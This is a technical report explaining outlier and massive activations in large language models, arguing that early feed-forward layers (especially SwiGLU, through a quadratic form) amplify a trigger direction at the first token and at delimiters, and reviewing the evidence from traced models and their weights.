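# Feed-forward amplification as an explanation for outlier activations in large language models

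## What are outlier activations, and where do they appear?

Outlier activations are numbers inside a trained language model that are far larger than those around them, often by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Researchers have found them in most of the large language models they have examined. The largest appear in the same few places whatever text the model processes, and in one well-studied model, setting four of them to zero wrecks its performance. Researchers still disagree about why they form. One explanation is that a feed-forward layer, a standard component of the transformer design behind most current language models, amplifies a few particular numbers when its input points in a certain direction.

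### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta that is the test case for much of this research, each vector has 4,096 entries, called dimensions. The vector then passes through 32 transformer layers, each made of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and an "activation" in this literature usually means the value of one of its dimensions for one token at one depth.

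Attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a query, scores it against the tokens' keys, and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then adds up the tokens' value vectors using those weights. Each layer runs several copies of this computation, called heads, in parallel. A causal mask prevents each token from attending to later tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to it.

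A feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights for every token. It expands the vector to a wider intermediate vector (typically three or four times as wide), applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original width. So if the layer outputs a huge value at the first token but not at the tenth, its input vectors at those two tokens must already have differed.

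Most current models use the pre-norm design, in which each layer works on a normalised copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the unnormalised original. The usual normalisation is RMSNorm. For a token's vector $h$ with $d$ dimensions,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}h_j^2},$$

where $g_i$ is a learned gain for each dimension. Suppose two of a token's 4,096 entries are 2,600 and 1,500 and all the rest are 0.2. The root-mean-square is about 47. Leaving the gain aside, the next layer receives roughly 55 and 32 in the two large dimensions and 0.004 everywhere else. Without the two large entries, each 0.2 would have come out as 1. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, prove that no normalised entry can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 here. An outlier therefore does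 not blow up the layers after it. What it does is flatten the rest of the token's vector almost to nothing.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named and defined the most extreme outliers. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state, meaning all dimensions of all tokens at that depth. Their first example is LLaMA2-7B with a short sentence as input, where at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in the hidden state qualify. In the state they tabulate, the top four magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median is 0.2. The fifth, 157, exceeds 100 but doesn't qualify because it is only about 800 times the median.

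All four are in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The tokens vary by model. In LLaMA2-13B, these activations appear only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also appear at words such as "and" and "of". The dimension numbers are arbitrary. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of a small model, Pythia-410m, that differed in their random seed, and no dimension ranked among the three largest in more than one run.

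Massive activations barely vary with the input text. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues then ran an ablation, removing or replacing these activations to see how the model's performance changed. Setting them to zero where they first appear raised the model's perplexity (its error at predicting text) from 5.47 to infinity and lowered its mean accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their average values changed almost nothing. The model's performance therefore depends on these activations, even though they carry almost no information about the particular text. For this reason, the paper describes them as biases, meaning constants that the network produces internally.

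Newer models mostly still meet the 2024 criterion. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied a version of it, with the median taken over a single token, to 24 sets of weights from eight open model families, and 20 passed. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed even though its peak of 7,968 is higher than that of some models that passed, because the median at that token is 13.9, which makes the ratio only about 570. Three Qwen3.5 models failed because their values are small overall; the smallest of them peaks at 122. At the other extreme, Gemma3-27B-it peaks at 696,320.

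Fixed thresholds work even less well for small models. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia, a family of nine models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a few values in layer 3 are far larger than the rest, as in large models, but they stay well under 100. The largest is only 83 times the median, compared with 2,350 times in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 times in Pythia-12B. Because a fixed threshold would miss the outliers in the smallest model, the paper instead tracks the max-to-median ratio, which is the largest magnitude divided by the median. None of the models has these outliers at initialisation, so they arise during training.

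The max-to-median ratio compares the largest value with a typical one, so it can rise even as the largest value shrinks. McClendon and colleagues observed this during training, when the median shrank faster than the massive activation. A token's root-mean-square measures the overall size of its vector, and how much the largest value contributes to it varies between models. In LLaMA2-7B, a couple of entries account for nearly all of it. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, removing the largest entry changed the root-mean-square by only about 5%, because many other dimensions were also large.

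Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier dimensions, which researchers noticed first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the line of work back to Timkey and van Schijndel, who reported dimensions with extreme values in GPT-2 in 2021. In a grid of tokens by dimensions, a massive activation is a single cell, whereas an outlier dimension is a column with large values at most tokens. The numbers below are invented, on roughly the scale of LLaMA2-7B:

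| Token | Dimension A | Dimension B | Dimension C | Dimension D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 2,600 | 1,500 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| is | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| warm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| . | 800 | 480 | 7.4 | 0.3 |

Dimensions A and B have massive activations at two tokens and ordinary values at the others. Dimension C is an outlier dimension because its values are large in every row, though they stay well below 100. Dimension D has ordinary values throughout. The term "outlier activation" covers the large values in A, B and C.

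Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether massive activations occur in outlier dimensions. They used a 2022 definition from Dettmers and colleagues, which counts a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 sequences. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such dimensions and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none of them contained a massive activation. An explanation of massive activations therefore does not automatically explain outlier dimensions.

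### Rise, plateau and fall

Sun, Canziani and colleagues list five properties that recur across models and prompts:

- Massive activations appear only in intermediate layers.
- They appear in only a small number of dimensions.
- The affected dimensions spike together.
- The ratios between those dimensions stay almost fixed.
- Only a small number of tokens show them.

Dimensions 1415 and 2533 spike together and in a fixed ratio, which suggests that a single event makes both large.

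Across depth the values rise abruptly, hold level and then fall. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then collapse. The long plateau follows from the arithmetic of the residual stream. Write $H_0$ for the token vectors at the start and $F_j$ for the $j$-th attention or feed-forward layer. After $n$ of these,

$$H_n = H_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} F_j\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_{j-1})\big).$$

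If an early term in this sum adds 2,500 to some dimension, every later total includes that 2,500 until another term adds about −2,500. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the middle layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the value hardly changes. Near the end, one or a few layers add a value of similar size and opposite sign. The amplifying layer (also called the "step-up block" or "ME Layer") is the layer whose feed-forward output first creates the massive activation. A cancelling layer (or "step-down block") is a late layer that removes it.

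The sum explains how a value can persist, but not why so many layers don't remove it. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) stresses that every later layer could, in principle, subtract the excess. It proposes that the weight matrices through which later layers read the residual stream are nearly insensitive to the outlier dimensions, even though every layer keeps adding something to them.

The most extreme values usually appear in the residual stream, which held the largest value in 22 of the 24 cases that Chen and colleagues measured. Redesigning the stream does not easily remove them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an experiment that gave small models a separate, protected channel for decoding their answer, and the outlier at the start token formed again inside that channel.

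Not all models show this rise, plateau and fall. Chen and colleagues found a sharp jump and a plateau in models such as Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, but a smoother build-up in Qwen3.5 and Gemma, often with the peak in later layers. Hybrid models differ more. They alternate full attention with linear attention, a variant that uses less computation and keeps a fixed-size summary of past tokens. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that outlier values in these models spike immediately before each full-attention layer. The values drop between spikes when full-attention layers are sparse, and the spikes merge into a plateau as those layers become more frequent. In models trained from scratch with a single full-attention layer, moving that layer also moved the spike, which is hard to explain by looking at feed-forward layers alone.

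### Attention sinks and low precision

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, so even when no token is relevant, the attention must go somewhere, and a token with little meaning of its own is a harmless place for it.

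Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the first token and the first full stop from layer 3 onwards, directly after the massive activations appear. The two are still distinct, since sinks are a pattern of attention weights and massive activations are very large values in the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that kept their sinks while their largest activations shrank drastically.

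Outliers also increase rounding errors when engineers store activations in eight bits or fewer to save memory and time. These formats often use one scale for a whole array of numbers. If that scale has to reach 2,622, an 8-bit format with 127 steps on each side of zero has steps of about 21, so a typical value of 0.2 rounds to zero.

### The feed-forward hypothesis

According to the feed-forward hypothesis, massive activations originate in the feed-forward part of one or two early transformer layers, whose weights strongly amplify a few dimensions when the normalised input aligns with a particular trigger direction. The first token and certain delimiters develop extreme activations because their vectors align with that direction, and residual connections then carry these activations through the network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues defend a detailed version of this hypothesis, and *Massive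 Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise traces the massive activations of LLaMA-3.2-1B to an early feed-forward layer.

Much of the argument over this hypothesis is about whether something else comes earlier, which can mean three things. It can mean earlier in the forward pass, the computation a model runs each time it processes text. In every transformer layer, attention runs before the feed-forward layer. It can mean earlier in training, which researchers determine from checkpoints, copies of the weights saved as training proceeds. It can also mean earlier in the chain of causes, which depends on whether outliers would still form if the network had lacked some component from the start. An answer in one sense does not settle the others. A feed-forward layer could be where an activation becomes huge on every forward pass, and its weights could still have grown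 that way because of what attention required during training.

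## How could a feed-forward layer turn an ordinary vector into an extreme one?

In LLaMA2-7B, an early feed-forward layer turns a vector whose entries have a root-mean-square of about 1 into one with an entry of about 2,600. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace this to SwiGLU, the feed-forward design of the LLaMA and Qwen models, which multiplies two projections of the same input. For a given token, the product is far larger than either projection when both are large, and close to zero when both are small.

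### From SwiGLU to a quadratic form

Let $x$ be the normalised vector that enters the layer for one token, leaving RMSNorm's learned gain aside for now. A SwiGLU layer has three weight matrices and computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t)=\frac{t}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Row $i$ of the gate matrix and row $i$ of the up matrix together define one hidden unit, and LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 of these per layer. Hidden unit $i$ takes the dot product of $x$ with its gate row $p_i$ and with its up row $q_i$, puts the first through SiLU and multiplies the two. The down projection then makes output dimension $k$ from a weighted sum of all the hidden units, with weights $w_{ki}$.

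SiLU works like a soft switch. For large positive inputs it returns nearly the input itself (SiLU(10) is 9.9995), and for large negative inputs it returns nearly zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat it as the identity for the tokens that develop massive activations. The value of hidden unit $i$ is then just $(p_i\cdot x)(q_i\cdot x)$, and the output becomes

$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(p_i\cdot x)(q_i\cdot x) = x^\top U_k\,x, \qquad U_k=\sum_i w_{ki}\,p_i q_i^\top .$$

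The expression $x^\top U_k x$ is a quadratic form, meaning that every term is a weighted product of two entries of $x$, so doubling $x$ multiplies the output by four. Each output dimension has its own matrix $U_k$, but these matrices share the same gate and up rows and differ only in the down weights.

The number $x^\top U_k x$ equals its own transpose, $x^\top U_k^\top x$. Replacing $U_k$ with the average of the two, $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$, therefore changes nothing in the output. The advantage of $S_k$ is that it is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions along which it only stretches or flips a vector. The eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. With unit eigenvectors $s_j$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_j$,

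$$y_k \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j\,(s_j\cdot x)^2 .$$

So the layer measures how much of $x$ lies along each direction, squares that amount, multiplies it by a gain and adds up the results. If one eigenvalue is much larger in magnitude than the others, its term dominates for any input reasonably close to its eigenvector. Call that eigenvalue $\lambda$ and its eigenvector $s$; the second is the trigger direction. Because $x$ has length $\sqrt d$, its projection onto $s$ is $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Squaring gives

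$$y_k \approx \lambda\,d\,\cos^2\theta .$$

The March 2026 preprint of the paper, since published at ICML as *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, has $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$ here instead. This must be an error, because the projection enters a quadratic form squared. The error matters because it would make the response linear in the cosine, which is a much weaker effect. *Which the Eye Fears* disputes other parts of the account but restates the derivation with the square.

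The leading eigenvalue, $\lambda$, can dominate the output even when it accounts for a small part of the matrix. In a model with 1.28 billion parameters and 2,048 dimensions, *Which the Eye Fears* compared the magnitude of $\lambda$ with the square root of the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. For the outlier dimensions, each taken at its highest layer, the median ratio was 0.39, compared with about 0.04 for a random symmetric matrix of that size. A ratio of 0.39 means that the leading eigenvalue supplies only about 15% of the sum of squares. But if the input has a cosine of 0.5 with the leading eigenvector, a quarter of its squared length lies along that direction, and the corresponding term is 512$\lambda$. The other 2,047 directions together typically add or subtract about 2.5$\lambda$, provided the rest of the input has no preferred direction and the positive and negative eigenvalues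 roughly balance.

### A worked example

Take $d = 4{,}096$. Suppose the first token's vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the trigger direction, and an ordinary token's vector has a cosine of 0.02. The second figure is about what chance would produce, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/64, or 0.016. The outputs are

$$4{,}096\times 0.25\,\lambda = 1{,}024\,\lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4{,}096\times 0.0004\,\lambda \approx 1.6\,\lambda .$$

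The first is 625 times the second. A layer whose response was linear in the cosine would give a ratio of only 25.

The table gives an example with $\lambda$ set to 2.5, which brings the first token's value close to the 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B. The last column shows a linear layer whose weights are scaled to give the first token the same value.

| Cosine with trigger direction | Projection | Quadratic layer | Linear layer |
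|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 102 | 512 |
| 0.02 | 1.28 | 4.1 | 102 |

A linear layer strong enough to give the first token 2,560 would also push ordinary tokens to around 100 or −100, depending on the sign of their cosine. Most tokens would then have large values in that dimension, so it would look like an outlier dimension that happens to contain one massive activation. The quadratic layer leaves ordinary tokens at about 4. Squaring lets one token's value become huge while the other tokens' values in the same dimension stay modest.

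A gain of 2.5 is plausible, since the outlier dimensions in the 1.28-billion-parameter model had a median leading eigenvalue of 2.19. With 2,048 dimensions, a gain of 2.19 could produce an activation of at most about 4,500, and the largest activation in that model was about 2,270. This compares a median with a maximum, so it shows only that the orders of magnitude are consistent.

### The same thing with one hidden unit

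A single hidden unit can do all of this. Suppose its gate row and its up row both point along $s$, with lengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and it has one large down weight $w$, into dimension $k$. Then

$$y_k \approx w\,(\alpha\, s\cdot x)(\beta\, s\cdot x) = w\alpha\beta\,(s\cdot x)^2,$$

and the gain is simply $\lambda = w\alpha\beta$. With both rows of length 1 and a down weight of 2.5, the first token in the example gives 32 at the gate and 32 at the up projection. Their product is 1,024, and the down weight turns it into 2,560. No single step in the calculation multiplies by a very large weight.

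Putting the real SiLU back changes two results. The ordinary token's gate value of 1.28 becomes 1.00, so its output falls from 4.1 to 3.2, which increases the contrast with the first token. The more important change is for a token that points the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.5. The quadratic form predicts an output of 2,560 for this token too, because squaring removes the sign. In the actual unit, its gate value is −32, which SiLU maps to practically zero, so only one of the two opposite directions triggers a large output.

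The two rows have to point the same way for this to work well. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, the unit's matrix has two non-zero eigenvalues,

$$\lambda_{\pm} = \frac{w\alpha\beta}{2}\,(\cos\varphi \pm 1).$$

When the rows are aligned, one eigenvalue is $w\alpha\beta$ and the other is zero. At 60 degrees they are 0.75 and −0.25 times $w\alpha\beta$, and at right angles they are 0.5 and −0.5 times it, so neither direction dominates. *PowLU* (2026), which proposes a replacement for SwiGLU, describes SwiGLU's output as approaching $x^2$ for large inputs, which assumes the aligned case, where the gate and the up projection receive the same number. It reports that a function with slower growth reduced sudden jumps in the training loss in models of up to 124 billion parameters. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), which is about training with 8-bit numbers, reviews earlier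 work that identified SwiGLU as an amplifier of outliers, and later work that extended this diagnosis to gated units in general and to pre-norm layers. These papers use "outlier" for any value that is hard to represent in a low-precision format. They support the claim that SwiGLU makes large numbers larger, but do little to explain why the largest ones occur at the first token.

Hidden units like the imagined one exist in real models. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes unit 7890 in an early feed-forward layer of LLaMA2-7B, whose gate and up weights are unusually large. The first token's vector has a high cosine with the unit's gate row and produces a very large value at its up projection, while later tokens' vectors do neither. Most of the unit's down weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one into dimension 2533, one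 of the model's two massive dimensions. This report calls such a unit a high-gain neuron; Li and colleagues call it a super neuron.

An amplifier can also rely on several hidden units with similar rows, which together give the sum in $U_k$ the same gain as a single unit could. *Which the Eye Fears* measured how concentrated each output dimension's down weights were, on a scale where 1 means that a single hidden unit supplies all the weight. Among the outlier dimensions, those with more concentrated weights tended to have larger matrices $U_k$. The paper suggests that this is due to dilution: if a dimension draws on many unrelated units, their contributions point in different directions and no strong trigger emerges.

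### What the mechanism accounts for

Two of the five recurring properties follow almost directly. Massive activations appear at only a few tokens because the squared cosine is tiny unless a vector is close to the trigger direction. They appear in only a few dimensions because a dimension needs a large $\lambda$ to produce one, and most dimensions do not draw on any high-gain neuron.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the affected dimensions share a trigger direction, which would make them spike together. One would expect this in the single-unit picture. If the same hidden unit feeds dimensions 1415 and 2533, the matrices $S_k$ for the two dimensions are multiples of each other, with the same eigenvector and different eigenvalues. A token that aligns with that eigenvector therefore triggers spikes in both dimensions.

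The fixed ratios then come for free. For two dimensions $k$ and $m$ with a shared trigger direction,

$$\frac{y_k}{y_m} = \frac{\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta}{\lambda_m\,d\cos^2\theta} = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_m},$$

and the token drops out of the equation. The four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B fit this closely. If the larger pair (2,622 and 1,547) belongs to one token and the smaller pair (802 and 477) to the other, the ratios are 1.69 and 1.68. The model would then give the weaker token a cosine about 55% as large as the stronger token's, since the square root of 802/2,622 is 0.55.

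There is some evidence against a shared direction. *Which the Eye Fears* compared the trigger directions of different output dimensions and found a typical cosine of 0.53 among outlier dimensions and 0.46 among ordinary ones. Both are far above the 0.02 expected by chance, so the directions are similar everywhere, and the outlier dimensions differ in their gain. But the cosines are averaged over all 16 layers, while the hypothesis concerns only one or two. The paper also counts a dimension as an outlier if any of its values exceeds five times the median, a much looser threshold than the usual 1,000 times. Averaging over so many layers and dimensions could easily hide close agreement between a few dimensions in a single layer.

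The remaining property, that massive activations exist only in intermediate layers, also requires a layer near the end that cancels them. The algebra allows for one because $\lambda$ can be negative. Normalisation leaves little of the affected tokens except their massive activations, so a late feed-forward layer with its trigger direction there could easily respond to those tokens and subtract what the early layer added. However, the derivation does not require such a layer to exist, so the mechanism allows for the fall at the end but does not imply it.

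The trigger direction is different from the affected dimension, because a feed-forward layer can respond to one part of the vector and change another. In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, only about 3% of the trigger direction's squared length lay in the outlier dimensions, although that is six times what chance would give. So the layer can make dimension 2533 huge even when every entry of the input vector is unremarkable, as long as the entries form the right pattern.

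### The learned scale in RMSNorm

The derivation has treated $x$ as having length exactly $\sqrt d$, which ignores RMSNorm's learned gains. Let $n$ be the normalised vector without them, with length $\sqrt d$, and let $G$ be the diagonal matrix of gains. Then $x = Gn$, and

$$y_k \approx n^\top (G S_k G)\,n .$$

The formula $\lambda d\cos^2\theta$ still holds if $\lambda$ and $s$ come from $GS_kG$ and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $n$. Because $G$ appears twice, doubling every gain quadruples the output. Unequal gains also turn the vector towards the dimensions they magnify. The gains are the same for every token, so they can amplify the first token's vector more than other tokens' vectors only if it is already relatively large in the high-gain dimensions.

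*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found this in Qwen3-4B, where layer 7 is the amplifying layer. RMSNorm magnifies the hidden state far more there than in other layers. The first token already stands out from the rest at the output of RMSNorm, and the feed-forward layer then turns this deviation into a massive activation. Normalisation acts first in the forward pass, but its separation from the feed-forward layer is partly a matter of notation. An engineer could multiply the gains into the gate and up matrices, set $G$ to the identity and have the same network. It is therefore more sensible to treat the learned scale as part of the amplifier.

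Some models use the older LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean first and adds a learned bias afterwards. The bias contributes a term that is linear in $n$ and a constant that is the same for all tokens. Neither can reproduce the effect of the quadratic term, so the contrast between tokens still comes mainly from that term.

### Layers without a gate

The feed-forward layers in GPT-2 and Pythia have two matrices with a GELU function between them, instead of SwiGLU. A hidden unit with input row $p$, bias $b$ and down weight $w$ therefore contributes $w\,\mathrm{GELU}(p\cdot x + b)$. Like SiLU, GELU returns nearly its input when that is large and positive and nearly zero when it is large and negative. These layers don't multiply the result by a second projection as SwiGLU does, so once the unit is on, its output grows linearly with the cosine between $p$ and $x$.

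These models nevertheless have massive activations. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) locates them in dimensions 447, 378 and 138 of GPT-2 and dimensions 130, 357 and 966 of a Pythia model, with values in the thousands. The paper tested whether these activations were a temporary overshoot in attention and rejected the idea, partly because the overshoots it measured were far too small.

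A GELU layer can still pick out one token by using a threshold. In the worked example, the first token's projection was 32 and the ordinary token's was 1.28. A bias of −8 turns these into 24 and −6.7, and GELU reduces the second to practically zero, so the contrast is even sharper than with SwiGLU. But the GELU layer needs larger weights or more hidden units to produce an extreme value. To get from 24 to 2,560, it needs a down weight of about 107, while the SwiGLU unit needed 2.5 with rows of the same length. It could also lengthen the input row, or divide the job among many hidden units that switch on together.

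For GELU models, the explanation cannot rely on the quadratic form or the alignment of gate and up rows. The trigger direction becomes the weighted sum of the active units' input rows. The ratios between dimensions are still fixed if one unit produces most of the output, because they are then the ratios of its down-projection weights. In both designs, the feed-forward layer responds strongly to one direction and writes the result into a few dimensions. Squaring makes this easier, but a model can do it without squaring.

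### A strong claim, a weak claim and five predictions

The algebra proves that a feed-forward layer could create massive activations, but whether it does so in trained models is an empirical question. People who say that feed-forward layers "explain" outliers may mean either of two things. The strong claim is that feed-forward layers cause outliers, so a transformer without an amplifying feed-forward layer would not develop comparable ones. The weak claim is that feed-forward layers usually produce them, but some other pressure in training may favour having them. The feed-forward layer would then be the easiest place to create outliers, and a network without that option might create them another way.

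The hypothesis makes five predictions that researchers can test:

1. The massive activation should appear abruptly, in the output of a feed-forward layer. An attention output that was already huge, or a slow build-up across many layers, would count against both claims for the model in question. The smoother rise in Qwen3.5 and Gemma is already an awkward case.

2. The weights of that layer should be unusually large and aligned. In a SwiGLU model this means a large leading eigenvalue for the affected dimensions, with gate and up rows pointing the same way. Looking only for a single giant hidden unit would be too narrow a test, since several moderate ones can add up to the same gain.

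3. Cutting that path in a trained model should make the massive activation disappear. This would show that the network needs the layer on each forward pass. It would not show that the layer acts alone, because cutting whatever aligns the token with the trigger direction should have the same effect.

4. Models trained from the start without such layers should have no comparable outliers. Only the strong claim implies this. If outliers form anyway, the weak claim survives, and the interesting questions become how large they are and which components make them.

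5. During training, the amplifying weights should grow no later than the outliers. A layer cannot produce 2,600 at a checkpoint where its weights are still too small to do so. If the outlier comes first, something else must have made it, at least to begin with. Weights that grow first or at the same time would fit both claims, and would leave open what made them grow.

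## Do trained models show a feed-forward layer producing the outliers?

Researchers have traced massive activations through more than a dozen trained models. In these models, the activations jump in size in an early layer. Wherever researchers measured attention and feed-forward outputs separately, the jump appeared in the feed-forward output. The weights of those feed-forward layers are also unusual in the way the hypothesis predicts. The ablations are harder to interpret, because several lack controls and one result contradicts earlier work.

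### Where the jump happens

Sun, Canziani and colleagues located the jump in seven Llama and Qwen models by recording the three largest magnitudes at every step of the forward pass, both in the residual stream and in the update each layer adds to it. They count each attention or feed-forward layer as one block. Odd-numbered blocks are attention layers and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward layers, so block 4 is the feed-forward half of the second transformer layer.

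| Model | Number of blocks | Amplifying blocks | Cancelling blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In LLaMA-3-8B, the seventh model, the values also jump early, and the cancelling block is the last of its 64.

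Every amplifying block in the table is a feed-forward layer in the first fifth of its network. Before that layer, the affected tokens have values about as large as those of ordinary tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, their vectors also differ from one another before the amplifying layer and point in almost the same direction after it.

The cancelling blocks are more mixed. LLaMA2-13B and both Qwen2.5 models use feed-forward and attention layers together, and in Qwen3-14B a single attention layer does all the cancelling. So attention layers can write values as large as a massive activation. This is easier at the end of the network than at the start, because the massive dimensions already dominate the layers' input. Even so, the first column of block numbers can't be explained simply by attention being unable to produce large values.

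*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues by elimination that only RMSNorm and the feed-forward layer could enlarge one token so suddenly within a single transformer layer. The cancelling attention layers make this argument seem hasty, but the paper also reports measurements. In Qwen3-4B, the jump occurs at layer 7 for questions about common sense, mathematics and logic, for open-ended text, and for inputs from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. Qwen3-4B adds no special start token, so its first token is whatever the text begins with, and an unusual embedding for one reserved token cannot be causing the jump.

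The same paper measured how narrowly a token's vector $h$ concentrates on a few entries, using

$$C=\sum_{i}\left(\frac{h_i^2}{\sum_j h_j^2}\right)^2 .$$

This measure is 1 if a single entry holds all of the squared length and $1/n$ if $n$ entries share it equally. The paper compared the first token with the other tokens after each of the three projections in every feed-forward layer. The gap peaked for all three projections at once only at layer 7. The first token's response is therefore already concentrated in a few hidden units before the down projection writes to the residual stream.

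The paper lists the layer where the jump occurs in ten models. The jump occurs at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and DeepSeek-7B-chat, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. The two Qwen entries agree with the block table, since blocks 8 and 14 belong to layers 4 and 7.

### One hidden unit in LLaMA-3.2-3B

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) gives the most detailed trace. It reports the two largest magnitudes at each step inside layer 2 of LLaMA-3.2-3B for one passage of text. No magnitude in the attention part of the layer exceeded 16. The table shows the magnitudes at each step of the feed-forward part, and its last column shows them with the outlier removed from the product of the gate and up projections.

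| Step | Two largest magnitudes | After removal at the product |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream going in | 16.03, 10.01 | unchanged |
| After RMSNorm | 4.19, 3.87 | unchanged |
| Gate projection | 13.67, 8.5 | unchanged |
| Gate after SiLU | 13.67, 8.5 | unchanged |
| Up projection | 36.5, 8.92 | unchanged |
| Product of gate and up | 499.25, 37.09 | 37.09, 5.09 |
| Output of the down projection | 328.25, 303.25 | 24.13, 22.38 |

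These figures closely fit the single-unit version of the mechanism. The largest gate value times the largest up value is 499.0, almost exactly the largest product, so both values must come from the same hidden unit at the same token. SiLU leaves the gate value unchanged to two decimal places. Down weights of only about 0.66 and 0.61 are enough to turn 499 into outputs of 328 and 303.

The second-largest product, 37.09, supports the same reading. Multiplying it by those two down weights gives 24.4 and 22.5, close to the 24.1 and 22.4 that remain after the removal. So the same unit probably also responded at a second token, but much more weakly. The ratio between the two output dimensions is 1.08 in both cases, as expected if one unit feeds both.

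The gate value is positive and the up value is negative, so this unit's gate and up rows have dot products of opposite sign with the first token's vector. This slightly corrects the simplest picture, in which the two rows point in the same direction. The hypothesis requires the rows to lie along the same line, but they can point in opposite directions, because two exactly opposite rows amplify as strongly as two aligned ones and change only the sign of the dominant eigenvalue.

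Raman and colleagues report that the massive activations originate in the same place in their other gated models. In GPT-2, which has no gate, the massive activations first appear immediately after the GELU function, which matches the threshold mechanism for ungated layers.

They also compared the early values with those the last layers add. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, dimension 788 receives −300.5 early on and +299.75 at the end. In LLaMA2-13B, dimension 4743 receives −1,211 early on, then +415 and +824 from the last two layers, totaling +1,239. This split between two layers matches the two cancelling blocks in the block table.

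### The weights behind the jump

In the quadratic-form account, each output dimension of each feed-forward layer has a matrix $U_k$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues calculated the Frobenius norm of these matrices, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, so there are about 131,000 matrices. Those with exceptionally large norms all belong to the massive dimensions in the amplifying and cancelling layers.

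In LLaMA-3-8B, the norms stand out at dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062, the same dimensions as the massive activations. Raman and colleagues found the two largest activations of the later LLaMA-3.1-8B in dimensions 788 and 1384, which apparently carried over between the releases. The match between norms and activations is strong evidence because the norms come from the weights alone, so someone could use them to predict the outliers' layer and dimensions without running the model.

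The explanation requires one dominant direction as well as a large norm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found such a direction in LLaMA2-7B for the massive dimensions, where the largest eigenvalue is orders of magnitude above the rest. Ordinary dimensions have no such eigenvalue. The down projection contains a few abnormally large entries, and the gate and up rows of the corresponding hidden units are nearly collinear. The researchers also checked their assumption about SiLU on 1,024 sentences. For the tokens with massive activations, SiLU barely changed the length or direction of the vector of gate values, as expected when a large positive entry dominates that vector.

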